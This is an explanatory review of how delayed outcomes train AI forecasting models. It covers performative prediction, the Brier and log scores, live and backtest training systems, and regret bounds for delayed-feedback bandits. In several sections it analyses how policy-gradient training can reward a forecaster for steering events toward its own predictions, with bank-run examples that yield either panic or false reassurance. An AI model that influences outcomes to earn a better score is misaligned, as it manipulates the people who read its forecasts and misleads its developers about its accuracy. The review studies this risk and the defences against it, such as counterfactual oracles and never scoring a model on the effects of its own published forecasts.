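# Resolution delay and credit assignment: how late outcomes train the forecasts that came before them

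## What happens between a forecast and the update that learns from it?

A forecasting model assigns probabilities to stated future events, such as whether a company will default this year. Many of the newer models are large language models that search the news before they answer. Forecasts are convenient training material because the right answer eventually becomes known without anyone having to write it. A developer can wait for the event, compare the forecast with what happened, and adjust the model to make later forecasts more accurate. A forecast's resolution is the moment when the answer becomes known, and the resolution delay is the time between the forecast and its resolution.

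Some forecasts change the thing they are about. A rumour that a bank is insolvent can make it insolvent, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, as Merton noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that affect their outcomes performative, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). Its opening example is a lender that charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast's influence is the change it makes to the probability of the event it predicts.

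If a forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicted, training that rewards the model for accuracy may also reward its influence on that outcome. This is harder to assess when the outcome arrives months later, after the world and the model have changed in other ways.

### A bank and five moments

Suppose a model's published forecast gives a named bank a 30% chance of failing within twelve months. Some depositors read the forecast and move their money. Interest rates rise later in the year, which hurts the bank for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The developer replaces the model twice with newer versions. The bank fails in month eleven.

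| Moment | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The model publishes 30% | Day 0 |
| Effect on people | Depositors withdraw money | The following weeks |
| Resolution | The bank fails | Month 11 |
| Retrieval | The training system looks up the outcome and attaches it to the stored forecast | Days or weeks after the failure |
| Training update | The developer adjusts the current model, by now the third version | Whenever the next training run uses the record |

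A question's outcome may not be retrievable as soon as the question resolves. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions that should resolve within a day. The model forecasts at 20:00, and at 20:30 the next evening the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. Over five days, an average of about 36% of questions had no retrievable outcome at the time of the lookup. Some sources published late, and some events may have been rescheduled or never taken place.

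A forecast's effect on people is the hardest step to observe. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes a bank run as a chain: one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, a second sees this and withdraws too, and the withdrawals accumulate until the bank fails. A bank that was insolvent from the start, and whose depositors noticed, can leave much the same record. The two cases differ in whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and nobody can rerun the year with a different forecast to find out.

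Even a forecast that contributed to an event may not have been decisive. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls a prophecy "transformative" if the event would not have happened without it, and "operative" if the prophecy produced the event but something else would have produced it anyway. Because interest rates also rose, the 30% forecast could be either of these, or it could have had no part in the failure.

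### Three lags that all get called delay

One lag runs from the forecast to its effect. Depositors might react within hours, or only after a newspaper reports the forecast in month three. A second runs from the forecast to the known outcome, which for the bank is eleven months plus retrieval time. The third runs from the known outcome to the training update and depends on the developer's schedule.

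These lags can vary separately. A longer wait for the outcome gives the forecast more time to influence it, but also gives other causes more time to intervene. If the question had been whether the bank would fail by tomorrow evening, most depositors would have had no time to act and the forecast could have had little influence, whereas a twelve-month question gives all of them time. Because of the update lag, the model trained on the bank's failure may not be the one that made the forecast.

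### Scoring the forecast

Training requires a measure of how good the forecast was, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The bank failed, so a forecast of 0.3 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the bank had survived the twelve months, the same forecast would have scored 0.3² = 0.09. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Han and colleagues use the negative of the Brier score as the training reward, as do the main experiments in *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent on resolved questions and adds up its rewards over several forecast dates.

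The Brier score encourages honesty, assuming the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability. If the event has a true probability *q* and the model forecasts *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is fixed, the forecast can affect only the first term, and the best choice is *p* = *q*. The second term measures the event's own uncertainty, which shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1. If the forecast influences the event, it changes *q*, so the model can also improve its expected score by making the event more predictable.

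### Two updates from the same failure

Whether training exploits that opening depends on the kind of update. A supervised update treats the recorded outcome as a fixed target and moves the forecast toward it. If the forecast was 0.3 and the outcome was 1, the slope of the Brier score is 2(0.3 − 1) = −1.4, so the update raises the model's forecasts for similar banks. The change is the same whether the forecast drove out half the depositors or nobody read it. Over many such banks, the average update is proportional to the gap between *p* and the failure rate that results from publishing *p*, so it is zero when the two are equal.

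In a policy gradient method, the model samples outputs, each output receives a score, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The 30% forecast scored badly, so the update makes it less likely, but nothing in the method indicates that the forecast should have been higher. Over many banks, the model publishes a range of forecasts, and the update favours whichever numbers scored best. Those scores include any effect the forecasts had on the banks. If alarming forecasts caused runs on the banks they named, they score well, and the update reinforces them whether they predicted the failures or caused them. Merton made a similar complaint about human prophets, who cite the course of events as proof that they were right all along. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that, in language-model agents, reinforcement learning may affect intermediate actions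 as well as final outputs.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves results about this difference and includes its own bank example. A newspaper publishes a model's probability *p* of a bank run, readers react, and the probability of a run becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). The following values come from putting forecasts into that formula.

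| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate once published. Supervised training that starts at 30% drifts down to 10%, because runs turn out rarer than forecast, and training that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The starting point therefore decides which accurate forecast the model reaches. A policy gradient follows the last column instead. From 30% it falls past 10% to about 3%, which understates the risk but keeps depositors calm. From 70% it climbs to 100%, which has the curve's best expected score because it makes a run nearly certain. Rewarding a forecast's influence can therefore produce false reassurance as easily as panic. The curve is invented, and nobody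 has measured one like it for a real bank, but the difference between the two methods' results does not depend on its exact shape. Perdomo and colleagues find a similar difference in a coin-flip example with squared loss, where the two solutions match only when the prediction has no effect on the coin.

The two updates can agree when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses a design in which the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. The reward is 1 if the option was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the probability the model had given it. On average, the policy gradient step is then exactly half the step given by the Brier score's gradient. This assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on which option the model picks, which is false when a forecast changes what depositors do.

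How much a policy gradient can reward a forecast for influencing its own outcome depends on which forecasts it compares. Han and colleagues sample four forecasts for each question and judge them against one another on a single shared outcome. If a developer published one of the four and it shifted the outcome, the shift would apply to the other three as well, and most of the advantage from it would cancel. It would not cancel this way if the forecasts were compared across different banks.

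Even when supervised training does not reward a model for influencing what it predicts, the process around it can. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy task with two targets, where an inaccurate prediction for one made the other easier to predict later. Ordinary gradient training did not produce learners that exploited this, but learners often did so when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. A developer who picks each replacement model by its track record is running a slow version of that outer loop, and the bank's forecaster went through two replacements.

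### When influence can earn a reward

Training can reward influence only if the forecast reached people who could act on it and its outcome later entered training as a score for that forecast. These conditions are not always sufficient, as the supervised case shows.

Backtests ask a model to forecast events that have already resolved, so they do not meet the first condition. No depositor can react to a forecast of a failure that has already happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train a model this way, hiding everything published after the forecast date from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the first condition for questions that are still open. Their "counterfactual oracle" receives a reward only in the occasional episodes when its answer stays hidden from everyone. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence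 Diagrams* (2019) explains that this should remove the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because the reward no longer depends on what happens when people read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use imaginary companies to show a drawback of this design. A company that would have earned 6 without a public prediction earns 7.8 once the oracle publicly predicts 6. An oracle trained only on hidden answers learns to predict the 6 almost perfectly, but its published predictions stay wrong because they don't account for the effect of publishing them.

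In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) target the second condition. They argue that using outcomes observed after deployment as a training signal would create pressure to steer the world. Their proposed training process therefore never scores a predictor on the consequences of its own published predictions, or uses those consequences to choose between saved versions of the model. The outcomes may still appear as ordinary observations in the larger dataset for a later training run. The next model could therefore learn that the bank failed, but the failure would not be used to score the 30% forecast.

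In live training, a developer trains on forecasts made before their outcomes existed, which meets the second condition by design. It meets the first only if people saw the forecasts and could act on them in ways that mattered to the outcome. When both conditions hold, they create the feedback loop that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes, in which a developer optimises a model and its deployment then shifts the data.

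Delay could affect that loop in three ways. It could slow learning, since the model learns nothing from the bank forecast for eleven months. It could also misdirect credit, which is the share of a later reward or penalty that an update assigns to an earlier output. The first forecast might be penalized for the rise in interest rates, or the update might reinforce habits that only the third version of the model has. Finally, credit could be lost, as happens when Han and colleagues' system discards a question because the answer was not yet online at 20:30. The claim that long delays act as a safeguard is plausible because credit can be misdirected or lost, but both problems would also weaken the reward for accuracy.

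## How long do AI forecasting systems wait for outcomes today?

Most AI forecasting systems don't wait for outcomes. Their developers train them on backtests, where the outcomes are already known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, which is that a training loop that waits for real events is too slow. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) also call training on unresolved questions impractical in *Forecast-Dojo*. The few published systems that do wait have waited about a day.

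### Training on events that are already over

A language model is trained on text collected up to some date. Its developer can look up what happened after that date, so they can pick a forecast date in that later period, withhold any news that came after it, and score the model's answer immediately.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated between July 2024 and January 2025. A second language model, which could read later news but not the forecasts, determined the outcomes. The forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, as described in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic gathered the research for each question beforehand, so training affected only how the model turned research into a probability. *AlphaBet* also trains the research step. Its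 agent searches a news archive that stops at the forecast date, and revisits each event on several dates before it resolves.

| Source | Resolved training questions | Test score before training | Test score after training | Score for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic's model) | About 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 |
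| *AlphaBet* | 1,028, most at several dates | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |

The rows use different scales. The first is the Brier score on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which the untrained model barely beat. The second row uses Metaculus's own score, where higher is better and 100 means perfect foresight. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would score 22.3. The third row is a Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all of a question's possible answers, so it can reach 2. The constant answer in that row gives every option the same probability.

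Mantic's test separates training and test questions by date less strictly than the test by Turtel and colleagues, in which every training forecast came before every test forecast. Mantic's training questions continue to December 2025, months after the tournament that supplied the test questions, so later events could have given the model hints about the outcomes it was tested on.

The two runs also used different rewards. Turtel and colleagues used the log score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For the bank that failed, a 30% forecast of failure scores about −1.2 and a 1% forecast about −4.6, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because its penalty is limited.

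The questions in these datasets took time to resolve. In Turtel and colleagues' dataset, the delays range from days to several weeks, and each training batch mixes short and long ones. But the developers had every outcome on file before training began, so they didn't have to wait any longer to train on a question that took six weeks to resolve than on one that took a day.

Chandak and colleagues trained their model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions that a language model wrote from old news articles. Most of the questions asked for a name or a place instead of a yes or no. They withheld news from the last month before each resolution date, so the model was learning to forecast at least a month ahead without anyone having to wait a month for the outcomes. They also compared training in date order with training in random order and found no notable difference. A live system can't choose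 the order because it has to take outcomes as they arrive.

These developers don't wait for outcomes, but they have to keep information from after the forecast date out of the data. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained their own answers. Training on questions with these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned shortcuts. The researchers also avoided ordinary search engines, because pages change after their publication date and the ranking of results can reveal what happened later.

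Backtests also limit the delay, because a clean test needs both the forecast date and the outcome to fall between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present. The base model for *AlphaBet* came out in July 2025, and its training forecasts and their outcomes fall between August 2025 and February 2026. The twelve-month bank question would not fit in that window, so backtesting on it would require an older model.

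*AlphaBet*, which covers seven months, offers some evidence that one late outcome can help train several earlier forecasts. Its 1,028 events produced 3,965 forecasting tasks, all scored against the final results. A model trained on one date per event had a Brier score of 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the model trained on several dates (lower is better). The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before settlement and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The multi-date model also had almost four times as many distinct tasks to learn from, which may explain part of the gap.

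Another version carried a notebook from one date to the next and scored slightly worse, at 0.630. Each date's reward goes only to the work done on that date, so a note that helps a forecast three weeks later gets no reward for that help. The researchers think this may be why the notebook did not help, and they leave assigning credit across dates to future work.

Other backtests also let the model find its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and filtered the model's web searches by date. Calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and how often events happen, improved by 30–40%, while search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) trained much smaller models and gave some of them access to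 past revisions of Wikipedia pages.

### Why a backtest cannot reward influence

In a backtest, the outcome is already settled when the model answers. If a bank failed last year, a 90% forecast of failure scores better than a 30% forecast, but neither can affect whether the bank failed. The model can therefore improve its score only by being more accurate. This is true even though all the backtests above use policy gradients, which can reward a model for influencing outcomes when that is possible.

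Forecasts that other people published at the time may still have influenced the recorded outcomes. If a newspaper's prediction started a run that made a bank fail, the data includes that failure, and the model may learn that banks tend to fail after such predictions. This pattern is real, so learning it makes the model more accurate.

A developer's own earlier forecasts could have affected the record too. Mantic's system began competing in Metaculus tournaments in summer 2025, within the period that its later training questions cover. There is no sign that its forecasts changed any event. If one had, the outcome would already have been fixed when the model trained on that question. The training would resemble a supervised update, because no new answer could score better by causing the outcome.

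Turtel and colleagues describe real-world outcomes as independent of the model. A backtest guarantees this independence for the forecasts it scores, but for a deployed model it would be an assumption. They did not evaluate training on a deployed model's feedback, and in January 2026 they described such training as under active exploration.

### FutureWorld's one-day loop

FutureWorld, which Han and colleagues introduced in April 2026, waits for outcomes. Each day it collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to release or impossible to settle with public evidence. About 2,000 usually remain, and the system keeps 500, balancing the subjects and avoiding near-duplicates. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F.

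The model answers at 20:00 and must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores all 2,000 attempts, four per question, each with its search queries, search results and final probability. Standard reinforcement-learning software is designed to receive a reward as soon as an attempt ends, so Han and colleagues modified an existing package to store attempts without rewards and add the rewards later.

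At 20:30 the next evening, source-specific programs try to fetch the outcomes, and the system fills in the missing rewards. An attempt that did not end in a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward. The next update trains the model on its search queries as well as its final probability, so it can be rewarded for useful searches. By then the model has already changed once since it made the forecasts, because the previous batch's update ran half an hour after it made them.

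On an average day, about 178 of the system's 500 questions have no outcome available at the time of the lookup, so the system loses them and more than 700 stored attempts. It never checks again, even if the answer appears the next morning. This wastes computation, and can bias training if late-resolving questions differ from the others. Han and colleagues wait two days before fetching the answers for their separate daily benchmark, which lets them score more of the questions. They name longer delays as a limitation of the training system and leave a better way of handling them to future work.

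Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight consecutive days. They saved a copy of each model after every day and tested the originals and the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and the Brier score and calibration error fell. Han and colleagues plot these results without giving exact scores. The trained models also outperformed the originals on a five-day benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not seen in training.

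These results show that a model can learn from rewards that arrive a day late. It is unclear whether it learns more than it would from a backtest of the same size, because the trained models were compared with untrained ones. Some of the improvement may come from learning to look up prediction-market prices, which the models could read. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these prices can give an agent a substantial advantage, but they have not measured how access to them affects the way a model forecasts.

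Nothing suggests that anyone published the training forecasts or acted on them. In the procedure that Han and colleagues describe, the system stores forecasts until the outcomes arrive, and the agent's only outward action is a web search. Even published forecasts could not affect some outcomes, such as the temperature in Dallas. They could affect others, such as the answer to a benchmark question about which words Google will use on its next earnings call, because executives could read them. FutureWorld used outcomes to update the agent that made the forecasts, but the forecasts had no way to influence those outcomes. Its gains therefore did not come from influence, and they don't show how strongly live training would reward it.

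### Live systems since FutureWorld

A more recent live system, EvoForesight, also forecasts a day ahead. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) Introduced it. If a live system's model searches the web, it cannot practise researching a question again after the event has resolved, because a search returns the answer. EvoForesight therefore has one group of agents gather and store evidence while the question is open. Another group turns the stored evidence into forecasts, and can repeat that step as often as training requires.

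The reinforcement learning part of EvoForesight's training is closer to a backtest, because the system samples new forecasts from the stored evidence after the outcome has arrived, when they can no longer influence the event. Each forecast receives a reward of 1 if the answer it rated most likely was correct and 0 if not.

EvoForesight also fine-tunes its model on successful stored attempts, including their forecasts. The forecasts are made before their outcomes occur, so this is live training. It would favour any forecast that helped to make itself come true, but no step in the training loop publishes the forecasts.

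Chen and colleagues ran this fine-tuning for two rounds, increasing the training set from 600 to 1,000 examples. The Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 in the first round and to 0.630 in the second. They note that the pace depends on how quickly real events settle the questions, and that waiting months would make each round slow and costly.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today*, come close to live training with longer delays. Their system, TimEvolve, forecasts numerical series and learns from each forecast once the period it covered has passed. By then it may have issued several more forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. The learning changes only the rules for combining forecasts, such as how much to trust each numerical model, and not the language model. The experiments replay existing benchmark data, so they involved no real wait for outcomes. Hu and colleagues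 also assume that the choice of forecast does not affect the outcome, which lets them score every stored alternative against the same result.

As of early December 2026, no published system appears to train a forecasting model live on outcomes that arrive weeks or more after the forecast, though companies may have private ones. Some researchers are trying to shorten the wait instead. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes learning from repeated visits to a question while it is still open. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August, still lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as a problem for future work.

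The time spent waiting is one likely reason for the gap. EvoForesight's two rounds used questions that resolved within a day. Two rounds of twelve-month questions, like the one about the bank, would take about two years if the second round had to wait for the first to finish.

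## How much does waiting slow a learner down?

A developer can start a new round of questions before the last one resolves, and the model can forecast every day and learn from each outcome as it arrives. But it then makes many forecasts before it has learned from earlier ones, and some will be worse than they could have been. Researchers have worked out how large this loss can be in the bandit problem, a simplified setting.

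### Bandits and regret

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and sees only the score of the option it chose. Suppose a forecasting system can start either from how often similar events happened in the past or from the latest news. It has to try both methods to find out which scores better, but it loses some accuracy each time it uses the worse one.

Regret is how much worse the learner's total score is than if it had always chosen the single best option. If the better method's average Brier score is 0.05 lower, and the learner uses the worse method 200 times, its regret is 200 × 0.05 = 10. If regret grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, the average regret per forecast shrinks toward zero.

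Forecasting developers often have more information than a bandit learner because, if the published forecast did not affect the outcome, they can also score unpublished forecasts against that outcome. They cannot do this for a method that would have searched the web while the question was open, unless they ran it at the time.

### Why delay is cheap when scores are stable

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds a fixed amount to the regret in a stable environment, where each option's scores come from a fixed probability distribution. They also found that delay multiplies the regret in an adversarial environment, where the scores can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent designed to mislead the learner.

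Their method for the stable case puts an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for immediate feedback, inside a wrapper that keeps a queue of unused scores for each option. When the inner algorithm picks an option whose queue contains a score, the wrapper passes that score on at once, and the inner algorithm picks again without any new forecast. If the queue is empty, the system keeps using that option on real questions until one of its scores arrives. Scores that arrive later from those questions go into the queue.

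This works because scores from a fixed distribution are interchangeable. When the inner algorithm picks an option, it can use the score from any forecast that used that option, so it runs just as it would without delay. Delay adds regret only when an option is used more often than the inner algorithm required. The number of extra uses cannot exceed the largest number of that option's outcomes that were outstanding at one time. With two options, the added regret is therefore at most the score gap multiplied by that largest number.

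If the system makes ten forecasts a day and waits one day for each outcome, about 10 outcomes are outstanding at any time. With a gap of 0.05 between the methods, the delay adds at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the regret. If each outcome takes a year, 3,650 are outstanding and the added regret is at most 182.5. A learner would add this much by using the worse method for the whole first year, before any outcomes have arrived. This happens only once, so over ten years the added regret averages at most 0.005 per forecast, a tenth of the gap.

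Chance variation in the scores may slow learning more than the delay does. Joulani and colleagues also adapt UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that picks options whose scores are either good or still uncertain. Even without delay, UCB1 guarantees only that regret in this example will be no more than about 1,680 over ten years, little better than the 1,825 from always using the worse method. The guarantee is loose, but a gap of 0.05 is hard to detect even when outcomes arrive quickly.

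Delays that vary at random can add slightly more regret than fixed ones. If they average a year and are independent of one another and of the outcomes, the expected peak number of outstanding outcomes over the ten years is at most about 4,060 by Joulani and colleagues' formula. This raises the maximum added regret from 182.5 to about 203.

How much waiting slows a learner depends more on how many outcomes are outstanding at once than on the longest wait. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022) give an example in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, where a learner's first outcome arrives only at the end of the run and all the others arrive immediately. The longest delay is the whole length of the run, but there is never more than one outcome outstanding. Similarly, adding one question about 2050 would barely slow a system that answers thousands of questions that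 resolve within a day.

### Why delay is expensive when scores can change

The queues stop working if an option's scores can change over time, because its score in March may be a poor guide to its score in December. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run parallel copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy makes one forecast and waits for the outcome before making another. If every copy is waiting when a new question comes in, the system starts a new copy.

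Each copy receives the outcome of one forecast before making its next, so its usual guarantee still holds. But the copies do not share what they learn. At ten forecasts a day, a one-day delay requires 11 copies. A one-year delay requires 3,651, each of which makes only about ten forecasts in ten years.

Without delay, regret in adversarial problems typically grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, *n*. Dividing the forecasts among *d* + 1 copies changes √*n* into (*d* + 1) × √(*n*/(*d* + 1)), which multiplies it by √(*d* + 1). The multiplier is about 3.3 for the one-day delay and 60 for the one-year delay.

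Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove this penalty was necessary for bandits, and later work reduced it. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, limit the regret to 4√(*kn*) + √(8*D* ln *k*), where *k* is the number of options and *D* is the sum of all the delays, measured in forecasts. The first term is the regret from learning without delay, and the second is the regret that delay adds. Delay therefore no longer multiplies the whole regret. But the second term keeps growing as the learner makes more forecasts, whereas in the stable case delay adds to the regret only once.

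The following table applies both results to the two forecasting methods over ten years, or 36,500 forecasts.

| Ten forecasts a day for ten years | One-day delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes outstanding | 10 | 3,650 |
| Maximum regret added by delay, stable scores with a gap of 0.05 | 0.5 | 182.5 |
| Maximum regret added by delay, adversarial scores | About 1,400 | About 27,000 |

The adversarial figures are much larger partly because the gap on any one question can be as large as 1, so the regret could in principle reach 36,500. With a one-year delay, the guarantee rules out little. For the full guarantee to fall to 0.05 per forecast, the system would need to run for about 19 years with a one-day delay and about 2,400 years with a one-year delay.

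A better algorithm could improve the constants but not prevent this growth. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) proves a lower limit for fixed delays, and Zimmert and Seldin's result matches it up to a constant factor. An adversary can keep the scores constant for the length of the delay and then change them. By the time the learner sees the first score from one stretch, the next has begun. Ten years with a one-year delay then amount to ten rounds of learning, each covering 3,650 forecasts. Seeing the scores of the options it did not choose would not solve the problem, because those scores would arrive late too.

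Real forecasting probably falls between the two cases. The best way to forecast bank failures might stay the same for years and then change when interest rates rise.

### Bandit theory in 2025 and 2026

A developer may not know whether the scores will be stable. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a single algorithm that comes close to the lowest possible regret in either case. It starts as if the scores were stable and uses the weaker options less and less, but still tests them occasionally. If the scores prove unstable, for example because a weak option starts doing much better, it switches to an adversarial method.

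In the stable case, this algorithm's extra loss from delay depends on the average gap across the options. For the two forecasting methods and a one-year delay, that loss is about 91 instead of 182.5, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Alternating between the methods throughout the first year would produce the same extra loss.

An ordinary bandit learner learns about each option separately, but training a language model on one question also changes its answers to others. Linear bandits are somewhat closer to language models in this respect. Each option's average score is a weighted sum of its numerical features, so the outcome for one option provides information about others.

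*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) shows that delay still only adds a fixed penalty in this setting. If the delay does not depend on the score, the penalty does not grow with the number of features. The best earlier guarantee multiplied it by the number of features to the power of 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 features. If the delay does depend on the score, a factor of the square root of the number of features (10 for 100 features) is provably unavoidable. In forecasting, the delay often does depend on the score. For example, the question of whether a bank will fail within twelve months resolves on the day the bank fails, but takes the full year to resolve if it survives.

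The results above apply to learners that adjust after every outcome, but developers usually update a model at intervals. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, study learners that can update only at times someone else has set. In the stable case, the harm from waiting depends on how long the learner must go without updating relative to how much evidence it already has. Making 3,650 forecasts without an update is risky after 100 outcomes but does little harm after 36,500. As long as no interval is much longer than all the earlier ones combined, regret grows at about the same rate as it would with updates after every outcome.

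In the adversarial case, Qiao and Wu find that regret is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the intervals between updates. Over ten years of forecasts, this makes regret about 19 times as large with yearly updates as with daily ones. Knowing the schedule in advance gives the learner little advantage, so unpredictable update times are not much of a problem in themselves.

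*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) covers choices along a continuous scale, such as how much weight to give the latest news. In its guarantee, the extra loss from delay grows with the square root of the total delay, as in Zimmert and Seldin's result.

### A late reward is as strong as an early one

The methods of Joulani and colleagues depend on a record that links each score to its forecast. In their setup, every score arrives with a timestamp that identifies the choice it belongs to. FutureWorld's stored attempts also link scores to forecasts.

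With such a record, none of these methods reduces a score for arriving late. If the bank fails in month eleven, the 30% forecast gets the same Brier score as if the bank had failed the next day. Delay affects when the learner receives the score and how many other forecasts it makes before then.

Likewise, a long delay can weaken a reward for influence only if something else goes wrong, such as the loss of the record linking scores to forecasts. Suppose an alarming forecast earned a better score because it helped cause a bank run. A year later, the record would still link that score to the right forecast, and the score would include the whole benefit of the influence.

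### Learning without the record

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. If rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 arrive together, the learner sees 1.4. It does not know which earlier choices earned those rewards, or even how many rewards the sum contains.

Their solution is to use one option for a long block before switching to another. With a fixed one-year delay, all the rewards that arrive in the first year of a block come from the previous option. A two-year block therefore gives an equal mixture of the two options' rewards, and a longer block gives a larger share from the current one. After a block for each remaining option, the algorithm drops those that look clearly worse and repeats the process with a finer comparison.

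If the learner knows the expected delay, its regret is only slightly higher with an incomplete record than with a complete one, and delay still adds to the regret rather than multiplying it. Pike-Burke and colleagues compared their method with the queue method in simulations with two options whose success rates were 0.5 and 0.6. Their method had higher regret, but the ratio of the two methods' regrets levelled off over 250,000 rounds.

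The learner must be able to choose when to use each option. Pike-Burke and colleagues call the credit assignment problem "hopeless" for a learner that only observes, unless it knows more about how the rewards arose. A developer could face this problem with old logs of total rewards from a period when the system switched methods with every question.

The missing record increases regret more in the adversarial case. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) also allows the effect of one choice to be spread over several rounds. Regret then grows with √((*d* + 1)*kn*), compared with √((*d* + *k*)*n*) when the learner knows where each score came from. For 100 options and a delay of 3,650 forecasts, the first is about ten times the second. Without the record, the delay and the number of options multiply each other, as in the parallel-copies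 method.

When a model is trained on individual questions, each resolved question identifies the forecasts that were about it. When the reward is broader than a single question, the learner cannot tell which forecasts led to it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of an advertising campaign on radio, television and the web, where the manager sees total sales change but cannot tell which advertisement was responsible. A forecasting company that trained its model on monthly subscription income would have the same difficulty, since someone who subscribes in June might be responding to a forecast from January.

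Investment systems can have part of the problem. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) studies language-model agents that manage portfolios and keep written lessons from past decisions. Such agents usually credit a lesson with the result of the whole decision that used it, so the record links each result to a decision but not to the separate lessons behind it.

Wu and colleagues measured a lesson's actual contribution by having the agent draft the same decision with and without it. In their tests on real market data, the usual credit had a correlation of only −0.03 to 0.11 with that contribution, but 0.91 to 0.97 with the performance of a portfolio that held every asset equally. The agents were mostly crediting lessons for how the market was doing when they used them.

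### What regret does not measure

Regret bounds describe how quickly a learner approaches the score of the best option. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that these bounds are hard to interpret if the learner's choices change later scores. Standard regret compares the learner with other options in the rounds as they actually occurred, including any effects of its own earlier choices.

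In one of their examples, choosing a certain option first makes every option lose 1 point in every later round, while any other first choice causes no losses. A learner that makes the bad first choice has zero regret, because no other option would have done better in the later rounds. Similarly, if a forecaster's first alarming forecast permanently drove away a bank's depositors, a comparison of later forecasts would not count that damage.

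In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study learners whose predictions affect outcomes. They prove that if such a learner's average regret shrinks to zero, the mixture of its successive models approaches a point where its predictions look optimal on the data they helped create. This is true no matter how people respond to the predictions. They present the result as reassuring because it means that ordinary learning methods tend to prevent runaway feedback loops.

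However, predictions with low regret can still have a harmful influence. In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, always publishing a 90% chance of a bank run gives zero regret, because no other forecast would have scored better on the resulting outcomes. Always publishing 10% also gives zero regret and the same expected score, but leads to one-ninth as many runs.

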